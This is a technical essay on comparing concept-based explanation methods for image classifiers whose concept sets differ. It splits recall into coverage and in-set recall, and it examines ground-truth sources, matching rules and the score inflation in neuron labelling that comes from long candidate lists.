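# Comparing concept-based explanation methods fairly when their concept sets differ

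## Where each method gets its concepts

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a neural network does using concepts a person would recognise, such as "striped", "hooked beak" or "has wings". The concepts a method can report make up its concept set, and these sets differ a good deal between methods.

Differences between concept sets make it hard to say which method is better. Suppose two methods explain the same bird classifier. One uses 112 attributes that experts picked, the other uses several hundred phrases that a language model wrote, and the second scores higher. The higher score may come from a better method, a better list of concepts, or both. If a photograph shows a forked tail and only one list contains "forked tail", only the method using that list can get credit for identifying it.

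Many explanation techniques for image classifiers produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to a prediction. In their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) point out that knowing which pixels mattered may not tell us what the network detected there. They count almost anything as a concept (a colour, an object, an idea) and sort explanations by what they link to a concept. An explanation may link a concept to an output class, as when "beak" counts towards "parrot". It may also link a concept to one unit inside the network, or show which parts of an image best represent the concept. Some methods explain a network that has already been trained, while others build the concepts into the network itself.

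Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, separate two decisions that earlier papers mostly left implicit. Concept semantics is the choice of which concepts to use and what they mean. Concept grounding means connecting each concept to patterns in the data, so that a model can detect it in a new image. The distinction matters for comparisons because testing which of two methods detects concepts better requires using the same concepts for both. The survey covers concept bottleneck models (CBMs), classifiers that score a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone. In its table of more than 100 works, about half take at least part of the list from a dataset's labels, and nearly as many take it from a language model or a vision-language model. No entry dated before 2023 uses such a model.

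### Concepts that people choose and annotate

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by example. An analyst who wants to know whether "striped" matters to a zebra classifier collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures; for some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the internal numbers that the network computes for each input, at some layer $l$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped activations from the random ones. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, $v_C$, is the direction of the concept, and Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on an image $x$ is the directional derivative

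$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C,$$

where $f_l(x)$ is the activation at the layer and $h_{l,k}$ turns it into a score for the class. The final result is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive. Since any random batch of pictures also yields a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose results differ significantly from 0.5.

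With this method, the user chooses the concept set at any time after training and can replace it by supplying another folder of images. The method reports only on the concepts the user thought to test.

CBMs in their original form are much less flexible, because the dataset's makers and the researchers fix the concept set before training, and a user who wants a different one has to annotate again and retrain. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network $f(g(x))$ in which $g$ maps the image to $k$ concept scores and $f$ maps those scores to the prediction. The training images need concept annotations. For knee x-rays, they used 10 variables that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. For birds, they used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 binary attributes for features like wing colour and beak shape. The bird annotations were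 noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label, even if its wings weren't visible in the photograph. This can be a problem when the attributes are used as the ground truth for scoring an explanation.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) removes most of that work. The method learns one concept activation vector per concept from 50 pairs of images. It then projects a trained network's activations onto those vectors and fits a sparse linear classifier to the projections. The images can come from a different dataset, so the user can replace the whole set of concepts without changing the network.

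Changing the concept bank can affect accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a bank of 170 concepts learned from annotated images gave 52.0% accuracy. With the same underlying network, a bank of 527 concepts from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph, gave 60.0%. The network without a bottleneck reached 70.1%. Changing the bank added eight points, but the choice of concepts may not account for all of them, because the ConceptNet vectors came from text and the others from images.

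### Concepts that a language model writes

The text vectors in that experiment came from CLIP, a vision-language model with one encoder for images and one for text. Both encoders map into the same vector space, so a picture of a zebra and the phrase "black and white stripes" should have nearby vectors. The distance between an image and a phrase can then be used in place of a human judgement about whether the phrase applies.

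In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) use the language model GPT-3 to generate the concept list and CLIP to supply the labels. They ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. They then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name or to a phrase already in the set, and concepts that do not activate CLIP strongly on the training images. After training the bottleneck layer, they also remove every concept that the layer does not reproduce well enough from the network's own features. The final sets ranged from 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, to 4,505 for ImageNet, which has a thousand.

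The prompts, the language model and the filter thresholds together determine such a concept set, mostly before training. The last two filters also make the set depend on the training images and the network. Two teams could start from the same GPT-3 answers, use different networks and unintentionally finish with different concept sets. A user can replace the list easily because nobody has to annotate images. Refitting took Oikarinen and colleagues under four hours per dataset once they had stored the activations.

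This paper includes a comparison close to the bird example at the start. On CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.31% accuracy with 211 phrases from GPT-3, against 59.60% for the post-hoc CBM, and they remark that their set beat the experts' set. Both teams say they built on a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CUB and taken from the same public collection. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% for that network without a bottleneck and 58.8% with one, while Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.70% for theirs without one. Each bottleneck therefore lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points relative to the unrestricted network in its own paper. Nearly all of the gap between the two methods was already there in the unrestricted networks, probably because the two teams prepared or tested them differently, so the comparison is weak evidence about both the methods and the concept lists.

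Later work in this family often shapes the list to suit the method. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) want each concept to correspond to a place in the image, so they have the language model GPT-4o write pairs of an attribute and a part, such as "black beak". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) presents the replaceable list as a strength because a user can restrict it to visual terms, add melanoma-diagnosis vocabulary or choose simpler words for a classroom. It also sets the list's size separately for each combination of model and technique for erasing concepts from the model's activations, after a test in which 50 concepts gave very different results under different techniques.

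### Labels for single neurons

Neuron labelling takes one unit of a network and a probe dataset, which is the set of images or texts a researcher runs the network on to explain it. The method outputs a word or phrase that describes what activates the unit.

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, set the pattern. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe how it works. Someone prepares a set of concepts and, for each concept, images in which people have outlined it. The method marks the region $M(x)$ of each image $x$ where the unit is strongly active and compares it with the outlined region $L_C(x)$, using the overlap divided by the combined area over the whole dataset:

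$$\mathrm{IoU}(C) = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_C(x)|}.$$

If the value for a concept passes a threshold, the unit counts as representing it.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) sorts neuron-labelling methods by the form of their output, and the same categories are useful for methods that explain other parts of a model. Network Dissection is a fixed-label method. Its list of words comes with images in which each concept is outlined, so a user who wants to add "rusty" needs someone to outline rust in images.

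Open-vocabulary methods do not use the outlines. CLIP-Dissect takes the images that most activate a unit, uses CLIP to compare them with every candidate word and returns the best match. A user can add a concept just by typing a word. The term "open-vocabulary" can mislead, though, because the user still has to supply the candidates and the method can only return one of them. The default candidates are the 20,000 most common English words, so a user who keeps the default is using a concept set that someone else chose.

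INVERT, another labelling method, combines base concepts into logical formulas. A formula such as "water or river, but not blue" can express more than any single base concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues class INVERT as compositional, but in their own comparison they followed earlier practice and limited it to one concept per label, so it chose each label from the 1,000 class names of ImageNet.

Free-form methods generate a description instead of choosing one. MILAN, from 2022, uses a captioning model trained on image regions that people had described. LINE, Zaigrajew and colleagues' own method, starts from ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. In each round, a language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator draws it, and the unit's average activation on the drawings becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds,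 the language model proposes one more general concept from the best three, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept. In one of their cases, LINE moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly.

LINE has no fixed concept set like the one in CUB, but the output of free-form methods is still limited. MILAN learned its phrasing from one annotated corpus, and LINE can find only concepts that its language model proposes and its image generator can draw. A user can change these limits by changing the models or, for MILAN, the training corpus. But the user cannot write out the concept set and check whether a given word is in it, which makes free-form methods awkward to match against any of the others.

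### Dictionaries that researchers discover first and name afterwards

In all the CBMs described so far, someone writes down the concepts and the model then learns to detect them. Knab and colleagues call this order top-down. Bottom-up methods start from patterns in the network's activations and name them later, if at all.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes the usual framework as dictionary learning, which represents each activation as a sparse combination of vectors from a limited set. One way to do this is matrix factorisation, in which the researcher collects activations into a matrix $A$ and looks for two smaller matrices such that $A \approx UW^{T}$. The columns of $W$ are the concept directions, and $U$ holds the strength of each concept at each position in each image. *FACE* (2025) represents activations in this form. The researcher chooses how many concepts to extract,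 and the data and the algorithm determine the rest. The output is a set of directions with example images but no verbal labels. Lee and colleagues note that in an older approach, which clusters pieces of images from one class, a person has to inspect the clusters to find out what they are.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train one on the image features of CLIP. For an input $a$ it computes

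$$\mathrm{SAE}(a) = W_D^{T}\,\phi(W_E^{T}a),$$

where $W_E$ expands the input into many more dimensions than it had, $\phi$ sets negative values to zero and $W_D$ maps the result back. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active features, which pushes most features to zero on any given image. No labels enter at this stage. Rao and colleagues used a large general collection of images, separate from the datasets on which they later built classifiers.

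Rao and colleagues then name the features. Each feature has a vector in $W_D$, and because the SAE reconstructs CLIP's own features, that vector is in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. They embed the 20,000 most frequent English words and give each feature the word whose embedding is closest to its vector. They then train a linear classifier on the named features, so the result is again a CBM.

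In such a model, the network, the training images and the size of the dictionary determine which features exist, while whoever supplies the word list determines what the features can be called. Rao and colleagues say that the word list can be chosen freely, and a user who replaces it renames the features without changing which images activate them. A concept can therefore be missing because the dictionary has no feature for it, or because the feature exists but the word list lacks the right word. To change the features, the user has to train a new SAE, and even then cannot make it learn a particular concept.

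This made scoring difficult for Rao and colleagues. Few datasets have concept labels, and those labels may describe different things in the image from the features the SAE found, so the team asked people to judge the features instead.

### What the scores measure

Papers that compare these methods use several kinds of score, and some use more than one.

- Concept recall is the share of the ground-truth concepts (those that annotators, a data generator or a judging model say are present) that an explanation reports, and concept precision is the share of the reported concepts that are really there. Jeon and colleagues measured precision by asking GPT-4o, which had also written their concept set, whether the concepts that contributed most to a decision were present in the image.
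- Task accuracy is how often a CBM predicts the right class, which Koh and colleagues keep apart from concept accuracy, how often it gets the individual concepts right.
- Agreement with annotators on importance compares the weight a classifier gives each concept with what people say about that concept and each class; a paper on metrics with nearly the same title as the survey by Poeta and colleagues, *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does this one concept at a time, across all classes.
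- Label-activation agreement asks whether a unit responds to what its label describes. One version, which Zaigrajew and colleagues use, is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph does. *CFM* (2026) works with overlap between a concept's active region and segments that people outlined, and in one of its measures keeps only the best-matching concept for each human label.
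- Faithfulness to the network asks whether the concepts an explanation calls important really drive the prediction. *FACE* sets the most important concepts to zero one after another, rebuilds the activations from what remains and records how fast accuracy falls. The calculation does not involve the concepts' names, so it works equally well on a dictionary that nobody has named.

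## How concept recall depends on the concept set

Of these scores, concept recall depends most directly on the concept set, because a method cannot report a concept that its set lacks. Take a single image. Let $G$ be its ground-truth concepts, $V$ the method's concept set and $F$ the concepts that the method reports, all of which come from $V$. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|},$$

where $F \cap G$ means the concepts that are in both $F$ and $G$, and the bars count them. (Recall also serves as a score for neuron labels, where it counts images instead of concepts and has failed basic sanity tests.)

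### Splitting recall into coverage and in-set recall

Multiplying and dividing by $|V \cap G|$, the number of ground-truth concepts that the method's set contains, gives

$$\frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|} = \frac{|V \cap G|}{|G|} \times \frac{|F \cap G|}{|V \cap G|}.$$

The fraction $|V \cap G|/|G|$ is coverage, the share of the ground-truth concepts that the method could have reported. The other factor, in-set recall, is the share of those concepts that it did report. In-set recall is at most 1, so recall cannot exceed coverage. For example, a method whose concept set holds 40% of the ground-truth concepts has a recall of at most 0.40, even if it detects all of them.

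The identity holds for each image but not for averages over images, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. In-set recall is also undefined for an image when the method's set contains none of its ground-truth concepts. Summing the counts over all images before dividing solves both problems but gives more weight to images with many ground-truth concepts.

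Here is an invented example with 20 ground-truth concepts and two methods.

| | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground-truth concepts in its set | 18 | 8 |
| Ground-truth concepts it reports | 9 | 7 |
| Coverage | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| In-set recall | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Recall on the 6 concepts that both sets contain | 0.50 (3 of 6) | 0.83 (5 of 6) |

Method A's recall is 0.45, ten points higher than method B's. B could not have matched A because its concept set limits its recall to 0.40. On the six concepts that both methods could have reported, B has the higher recall, finding five while A finds three.

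To split A's lead between the two factors, we can multiply the difference in each factor by the average of the other across A and B, a common way to divide up a difference between two products. Coverage then adds $(0.90 - 0.40) \times 0.6875 \approx 0.34$, which is more than A's whole ten-point lead, and in-set recall subtracts $(0.875 - 0.50) \times 0.65 \approx 0.24$.

Finding out how B would perform with A's longer concept set requires running B with that set. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.875 to get 0.79 is not a reliable way to predict the result, because B's eight concepts may be easy ones, such as plain colours, and a longer list also gives B more wrong concepts to report.

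In-set recall on its own has a related weakness, since it tests A on 18 concepts and B on 8. Restricting the score to shared concepts gives both methods the same test. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which compares language models with human data about everyday objects, does this from the start. It keeps only concepts on which every condition can be scored, because "a condition scored on a different subset is not a comparison". This restriction reduced the pool to 1,118 nouns. The tightest limit came from a dataset of word associations, which overlapped with the rest by only about 67%, and the pool leans towards natural kinds because of how that dataset's makers built their word list. The loss is greater in the invented example, where the shared test drops 14 of the 20 ground-truth concepts and B leads by only two concepts on the remaining six.

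### Who supplies the ground truth

The analysis so far takes $G$ as given, but someone has to supply it. If they draw it from one method's concept set, that method has full coverage by construction. In the invented example, the choice of concept set changes both methods' recall, even though the concepts each one reports stay the same. Suppose the annotators had worked from B's list, so that $G$ contained only the eight concepts in B's set. B's recall would be 0.875. A's set contains six of those concepts and A reported three, so its recall would be 0.375. If the annotators had worked from A's list instead, A's recall would be 0.50 and B's, with 5 of 18 concepts reported, would be 0.28.

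Jeon and colleagues ran a recall test in which this problem is smaller, because all four models started from the same concept set, written by GPT-4o. When they built that set, they also had GPT-4o match concepts to classes, for instance by picking the right description of a species' tail from a list that included "forked tail" and "rounded tail". For the recall test, they asked GPT-4o which of the concepts matched to an image's class were present in the image, and used those as the ground truth. Recall was the share of these that appeared among the model's top $k$ concepts.

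Their own model is the locality-aware CBM. They compared it with the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues, with LaBo, which uses CLIP's similarity between image and phrase directly as the concept score, and with VLG-CBM, which learns its concepts from the output of an object detector. The datasets were CUB, a set of 398 animal classes from ImageNet, photographs of 196 car models, and a collection of skin-disease images called Fitzpatrick17k. Recall in percent was:

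| Model | CUB | ImageNet animals | Cars | Skin disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free CBM | 14.06 | 6.55 | 13.64 | 3.99 |
| LaBo | 16.63 | 3.49 | 10.00 | 3.93 |
| VLG-CBM | 39.51 | 48.66 | 39.85 | 20.84 |
| Locality-aware CBM | 41.46 | 45.30 | 42.90 | 20.62 |

The locality-aware CBM leads VLG-CBM by two or three points on birds and cars, trails it by about three on animals and is level with it on skin disease. Jeon and colleagues warn against reading the table as a precise comparison with the baselines, because they tested recall on only a subset of concepts. We think their caution is also justified because $G$ excludes any concept that GPT-4o did not match to the class, even if it is plainly visible in the image. If a young bird has plumage unlike the typical adult's, for example, correctly predicting the unusual colour does not count towards recall.

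The gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is much larger, and coverage may explain part of it. The label-free CBM discards concepts during training. Jeon and colleagues mention this filtering when explaining why the method has fewer example images, but they do not say how many ground-truth concepts it removed. For the label-free CBM's in-set recall on CUB to equal VLG-CBM's overall recall of 39.51%, its coverage would have to be about 36%, which means the filter would have had to remove nearly two thirds of the ground-truth concepts. On the ImageNet animals, it would have had to remove about 87%. Coverage could therefore explain that much of the gap only if the filtering was very severe. Jeon and colleagues ran LaBo without its usual concept-selection step, so it did not lose concepts this way, but its recall was about as low. LaBo's low recall must therefore come mostly from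 how it ranks concepts.

Using human annotations as ground truth avoids having one language model write the concepts, assign them to classes and judge them. Jeon and colleagues repeated their precision test on CUB with the dataset's own concepts and annotations, and the three models they included ranked in the same order as before. Precision was 23.71% for the label-free CBM, 55.17% for VLG-CBM and 62.75% for the locality-aware CBM, all lower than when GPT-4o was the judge. Because the concept set and the judge both changed, we can't say which caused the drop. They did not report recall in this setting.

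Human labels can distort recall too. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each bird species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. This lowers recall for a method that reports only what is visible in the photograph, and raises it for one that guesses the species and lists its typical features.

### How many concepts a method reports, and in what order

Since a CBM scores every concept in its set, researchers have to decide which of them count as reported before they can calculate recall, and they usually take the top $k$. This puts a second ceiling on recall:

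$$\text{recall} \le \frac{\min(k,\ |V \cap G|)}{|G|}.$$

An explanation that reports ten concepts can reach a recall of at most 0.33 if the ground truth contains 30. The concept existence metric in the metrics paper *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* is a form of precision. It measures the share of the top $l$ concepts that annotators marked as present in the image, so the same ten concepts could score 1.0. For a given image and cut-off $l$, recall equals this precision multiplied by $l/|G|$, where $|G|$ is the size of the ground truth, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without both numbers.

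Jeon and colleagues state $k$ only for the precision test, where it was 10, or 5 for the ImageNet animals. They chose 5 because some baselines often had fewer than five active concepts, meaning concepts with both a positive score and a positive contribution to the predicted class. If the recall test also excluded inactive concepts, those baselines would have had fewer than $k$ concepts to count, and so a lower maximum possible recall than the other methods.

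The order of the concepts also matters. They can be ranked by concept score, which measures how strongly the model detects the concept, or by contribution, which is the score multiplied by the concept's weight for the predicted class. On CUB, LaBo had a precision of 72.81% when its concepts were ranked by contribution, the second best of the four models, but 45.96% when they were ranked by score, the worst. The recall table above uses scores. We don't know LaBo's recall with contributions, but the precision results suggest it could be quite different. The metrics paper argues that scores alone are a misleading measure of importance, because the classifier's weights can greatly increase or decrease a concept's effect on the prediction. That is a good reason to rank by contribution when studying what drove the decision, though scores seem more appropriate for studying only what the model detected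 in the image.

Near-duplicate concepts make the cut-off harder to interpret. Suppose a method's top ten includes "black wing", "dark wing", "solid black wing" and "wing with black feathers". If the ground truth has ten concepts and only one is about the wing's colour, these four phrases can match only that one, so recall cannot exceed 0.70. A method whose set has no near-duplicates could reach 1.0. But if the ground truth comes from the same set as the four phrases, all four may be in $G$, and the method gets four matches for detecting one black wing.

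Something like this may have happened in the test by Jeon and colleagues. For the precision test, they told GPT-4o not to be strict and to accept partial matches. If a bird has greyish-brown colouring, for example, GPT-4o should count both "gray feather" and "brown feather" as present. They say they queried the candidates for recall in a similar way. One patch of colour could therefore add two concepts to the ground truth, and a model that identified only one of them would have 50% recall on that pair.

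The cut-off also makes coverage and in-set recall depend on each other. Adding concepts to $V$ can raise coverage, but some of the new concepts will take places in the top $k$ from ground-truth concepts that the method would otherwise have reported. Researchers therefore have to decide how large to make $V$. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* chooses the size separately for each model. It ranks the candidate concepts by their average activation in that model, then considers the sets made of the first $n$ concepts, for $n$ up to 1,500. Two networks that start from the same candidates can thus end up with different concept sets, and so different coverage of the same ground truth.

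### When two concepts count as the same

To compute $F \cap G$, researchers need a rule for deciding when a reported concept matches a ground-truth concept. The decomposition works with any rule, provided coverage and recall use the same one. Coverage becomes the share of ground-truth concepts that match something in $V$, and recall becomes the share that match something in $F$. A looser rule can raise both.

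Exact string matching is the strictest option. *Consistency Without Alignment* uses it to link its sources, so words that differ only in capitalization or word form, such as singular and plural, don't match. Ignoring capitalization would have added nine concepts, but people had responded to two of them as personal names, so the strictness made sense there. Exact matching would work badly for phrases written by a language model, since "hooked beak" and "beak with a hook" would not match.

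Most of the difficulty comes from differences in granularity. If the ground-truth concept is "sparrow" and a method reports "bird", the answer is correct but less specific. Exact matching gives it no credit, while a lenient judge might give it full credit. Two recent papers outside image classification show how much the choice of matching rule can matter.

*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) measures how many published ecological patterns an AI system recovers from data. A language model compares each of the system's claims with the full list of patterns and gives a score from 0 to 2. A pattern counts as discovered if any claim scores at least 1, so partial matches count fully towards recall. A claim that is more general than the pattern can still score 2 if the mechanism is the same. For example, a claim that migratory insects move north in spring counts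 as an exact match for a pattern about monarch butterflies. Each claim can match only one pattern, which limits how much a system can benefit from vague claims. Otherwise, a single broad claim about seasonal migration might match every migration pattern on the list.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) evaluates an agent that looks for the main concepts in collections of text, including summaries of US congressional bills. Its judge accepts a proposed concept if it is even partially related to any reference concept. A separate score for the whole list is 1 if the proposals cover every reference concept, 0 if they cover none, and 0.5 otherwise. This score is a very coarse substitute for recall, because with 20 reference concepts, a method that found one would get the same 0.5 as a method that found 19.

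The same paper deals with near-duplicates by having another judge mark redundant concepts. "Tax incentives" counts as redundant after "Tax law", since tax law includes it. This helps show when a long list repeats itself, but the result depends on the list's order. If "Tax incentives" came first, the judge would mark "Tax law" as redundant. Removing redundant concepts could then affect recall against a ground truth that used only the broader term.

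A rule based on data instead of wording doesn't need a judge to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) use one in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, in an experiment where they chose the true concepts themselves. They took real clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and had a language model record five facts about each patient: whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. They then simulated an outcome from those facts. Each method had to predict the outcome from the notes and, in doing so, work out which facts mattered. The language model that proposed concepts had no prior knowledge of the outcome.

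BC-LLM revises its concepts repeatedly instead of beginning with a fixed list. At each step, it drops one concept from the model, prompts a language model for possible replacements based on part of the data, and uses the rest of the data to decide whether to accept one. The result is a collection of plausible models, so a true concept that appears in 60% of them counts as 0.6 towards recall. BC-LLM was compared with a method that prompts a language model for all the concepts in one pass, and with a boosting method that adds concepts by looking at cases where the current model does badly.

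Feng and colleagues trained on 100, 200, 400 and 800 notes, with four repetitions. They report that BC-LLM recovered the true concepts better than the other methods, although they show recall only in a chart. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five true concepts. We find this simulation more informative about concept recovery than a test on ordinary photographs, because the true concepts are known. However, it covers only one simulated outcome with five concepts, most of them common topics in a patient's social history. Recovery might be harder for concepts that a language model would rarely propose.

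A learned concept counted as correct if its yes-or-no answers across the notes had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the answers for a true concept. Using the absolute value lets opposites match, such as "does not mention smoking" and "mentions smoking". Feng and colleagues checked the matched pairs by hand and found that they were always closely related. This suggests that false matches were rare, but it doesn't show how many reasonable matches fell below 0.5.

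With this rule, whether a broad concept matches a narrow one depends on how common each is in the data. Suppose a fraction $b$ of images show a bird and a fraction $n$ show a sparrow. Every sparrow is a bird, so with perfect annotations the correlation between the two concepts is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{n(1-b)}{b(1-n)}}.$$

If half of the images show birds and half of those birds are sparrows, $r$ is about 0.58, and "bird" matches "sparrow". If only a tenth of the birds are sparrows, $r$ is about 0.23 and they don't match. Changing the probe dataset could therefore change a method's recall, even if the method reports the same words and the ground truth stays the same. The rule can also match concepts with different meanings if they usually occur together.

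Near-duplicates can also enter the model. Feng and colleagues' example prompt includes an instruction not to propose a concept that would agree with an existing one in more than 95% of cases. But two concepts can agree much less often than that and still match the same true concept under the matching rule. If 40% of patients have ever smoked and 20% smoke now, the two concepts agree for 80% of patients and have a correlation of about 0.61. Both could enter the model, and both would match the true concept about smoking. BC-LLM had six places for five true concepts in this experiment, so it could include one duplicate and still recover all five, but with two duplicates it would miss at least one.

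### Why coverage still deserves credit

We think separating out coverage is unfair to methods with good concept sets. If A reports nine of the 20 concepts and B reports seven, the user learns more from A, and may not care whether B missed the others because of poor detection or a short list. Feng and colleagues note that when a candidate list lacks an important concept, the resulting model may be inaccurate and may mislead people about which concepts are relevant. In a clinical setting, the model could attribute a patient's risk to a listed concept that happens to correlate with the missing one.

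For some methods, finding the concepts is the main contribution. BC-LLM, for example, is supposed to discover concepts that nobody listed in advance, so giving every method the same five concepts would remove most of what the experiment was testing.

Credit for coverage should depend on where the concept list came from and how hard it is to replace. If method A's list covers more ground-truth concepts than method B's, but B is a label-free CBM, a user might be able to give B the same list in an afternoon. A's advantage in coverage would then be weak evidence of a difference between the methods. If B needs human annotations for every concept, a longer list could take months of work, and low coverage is a real limitation. A single recall figure does not distinguish these cases. Reporting coverage and in-set recall separately does, and it only requires counting the ground-truth concepts in each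 set. A user who plans to keep a method's existing list can look at overall recall, while one who plans to supply a different list should care more about recall on shared concepts.

*AnyBottle* (2026) takes a similar approach to accuracy. Because its baselines use different concept sources and underlying networks, it reports how far each model's accuracy falls below that of its teacher, the model it learns to imitate, rather than comparing absolute accuracy. In-set recall likewise measures a method against what it could have achieved. Neither measure makes the tests equally difficult, so we still want recall on the shared concepts wherever there are enough of them.

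Free-form methods have no written concept set to count, so researchers could run such a method many times and record which ground-truth concepts it proposes at least once. This would give a lower bound on coverage, because a concept that never came up in 50 runs might still come up in the next one.

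## Neuron labels: candidate words and how labels are scored

A neuron-labelling method usually gives each unit one label, the highest-scoring candidate in the concept set. The set therefore determines which labels are possible, and a larger set gives the method more chances to find a high-scoring word, including words that fit the unit only by accident.

### From activations to a label

CLIP-Dissect is a good method to follow step by step, because it keeps the images and the candidate words separate. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, start with a trained network, a probe dataset and a list of candidate words. They run CLIP's image encoder on every probe image and its text encoder on every word, and store how well each pair agrees in a matrix $P$, where $P_{i,m}$ is the inner product of image $i$ and word $t_m$. Next they run the network on the same images and record the activation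 of unit $k$ on each one, which gives a vector $q_k$ with one number per image. Finally they compare $q_k$ with every word's column of $P$ and keep the best match:

$$\text{label}(k) = \arg\max_{m}\ \text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P).$$

The choice of similarity function strongly affects how many units are labeled correctly. When a network's final-layer units were labeled from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, plain cosine similarity found the right name for 15.9% of units, while the function that Oikarinen and Weng adopted found it for 95.0%. Their function measures how probable a word is for the 100 images that most activate the unit. It then subtracts a term for how probable the word is for other units' top images, which keeps a word that fits all images from being chosen for every unit.

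CLIP calculates those probabilities by comparing each word with all the other candidates, so adding words to the list can change the scores of words already on it.

Network Dissection follows the same pattern with its overlap score, IoU, and gives no label if the best concept's overlap is 0.04 or less.

### Why longer lists get higher scores

Suppose a unit responds to nothing that any candidate describes, so every score is noise. If the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest of 100 will average about 2.5, the highest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. A method with 10,000 candidates would therefore report a much higher best score than one with 100, although both labels would be meaningless.

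The advantage that a longer list of candidate words gains by chance depends on the number of images behind each score. The correlation between two unrelated quantities, measured on $N$ independent images, has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 images, the best of 100 unrelated words would reach a correlation of about 0.25 by chance, and the best of 10,000 about 0.37. With 10,000 images, these figures would be 0.025 and 0.039, which are small enough to ignore for most purposes. Real probe datasets fall between these cases, since fifty photographs of the same kind of dog provide less information than fifty unrelated photographs. Real candidate words also overlap in meaning, so a list of 10,000 behaves like a shorter list of independent words.

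A long list can also lead to worse labels. Take an invented unit whose activation has a true correlation of 0.30 with "snow", and suppose that every other word on the list is unrelated to it. We choose the label using 100 images and then test it on new ones. Approximate results are:

| | 100 unrelated words | 10,000 unrelated words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often "snow" wins | 69% | 22% |
| Winner's average correlation on the images used to choose it | 0.32 | 0.38 |
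| Winner's average correlation on new images | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The longer list looks better on the original images but is clearly worse on new ones. The winning word won partly because noise in the original images happened to raise its score. The noise in new images is independent of that choice, so the winner's average score there falls to its true correlation. If no candidate is related to the unit, that average is zero for a list of any length.

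Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, therefore recommend that researchers never score a label on the data they used to produce it. Using separate data removes the inflation, but it doesn't make the label more accurate. It works only if the researcher sets the test images aside before making any choices. Trying five concept sets and reporting the one with the best test score brings back a little of the inflation.

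### Experiments that change the list

Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested three concept sets while holding everything else fixed in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. Their labels are weighted sums of concepts, because a single unit can respond to several things. One unit in their ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. A method that uses only the top images would miss the dogs. This problem seems common. When they switched off each unit in turn and measured the effect on the network's output, the top 0.2% of images accounted for only about 1.5% of a unit's total effect.

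They split the probe images into 70% for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, estimates how likely each candidate is to be present in each image, and a sparse regression then predicts the unit's activation from those estimates. They build a short label from the highest-weighted candidates, one concept at a time, adding a concept only if it raises the correlation on the validation images by more than 0.02. The labels average between four and five concepts.

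To score a label, they have a different SigLIP model predict the unit's activation on the 10,000 test images from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, and they call the procedure simulation. For the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average scores were:

| Concept set | Size | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class names, Network Dissection's concepts and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.3772 |
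| Most common English words | 20,000 | 0.3561 |
| ImageNet class names | 1,000 | 0.3378 |

The largest list came second. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it is noisier and lacks some of the precise class names that help describe ImageNet pictures. Both explanations are plausible, but the lists differ in content as well as length, so we can't tell whether the extra words themselves did any harm. Adding random words to the list of 8,438 would test that directly.

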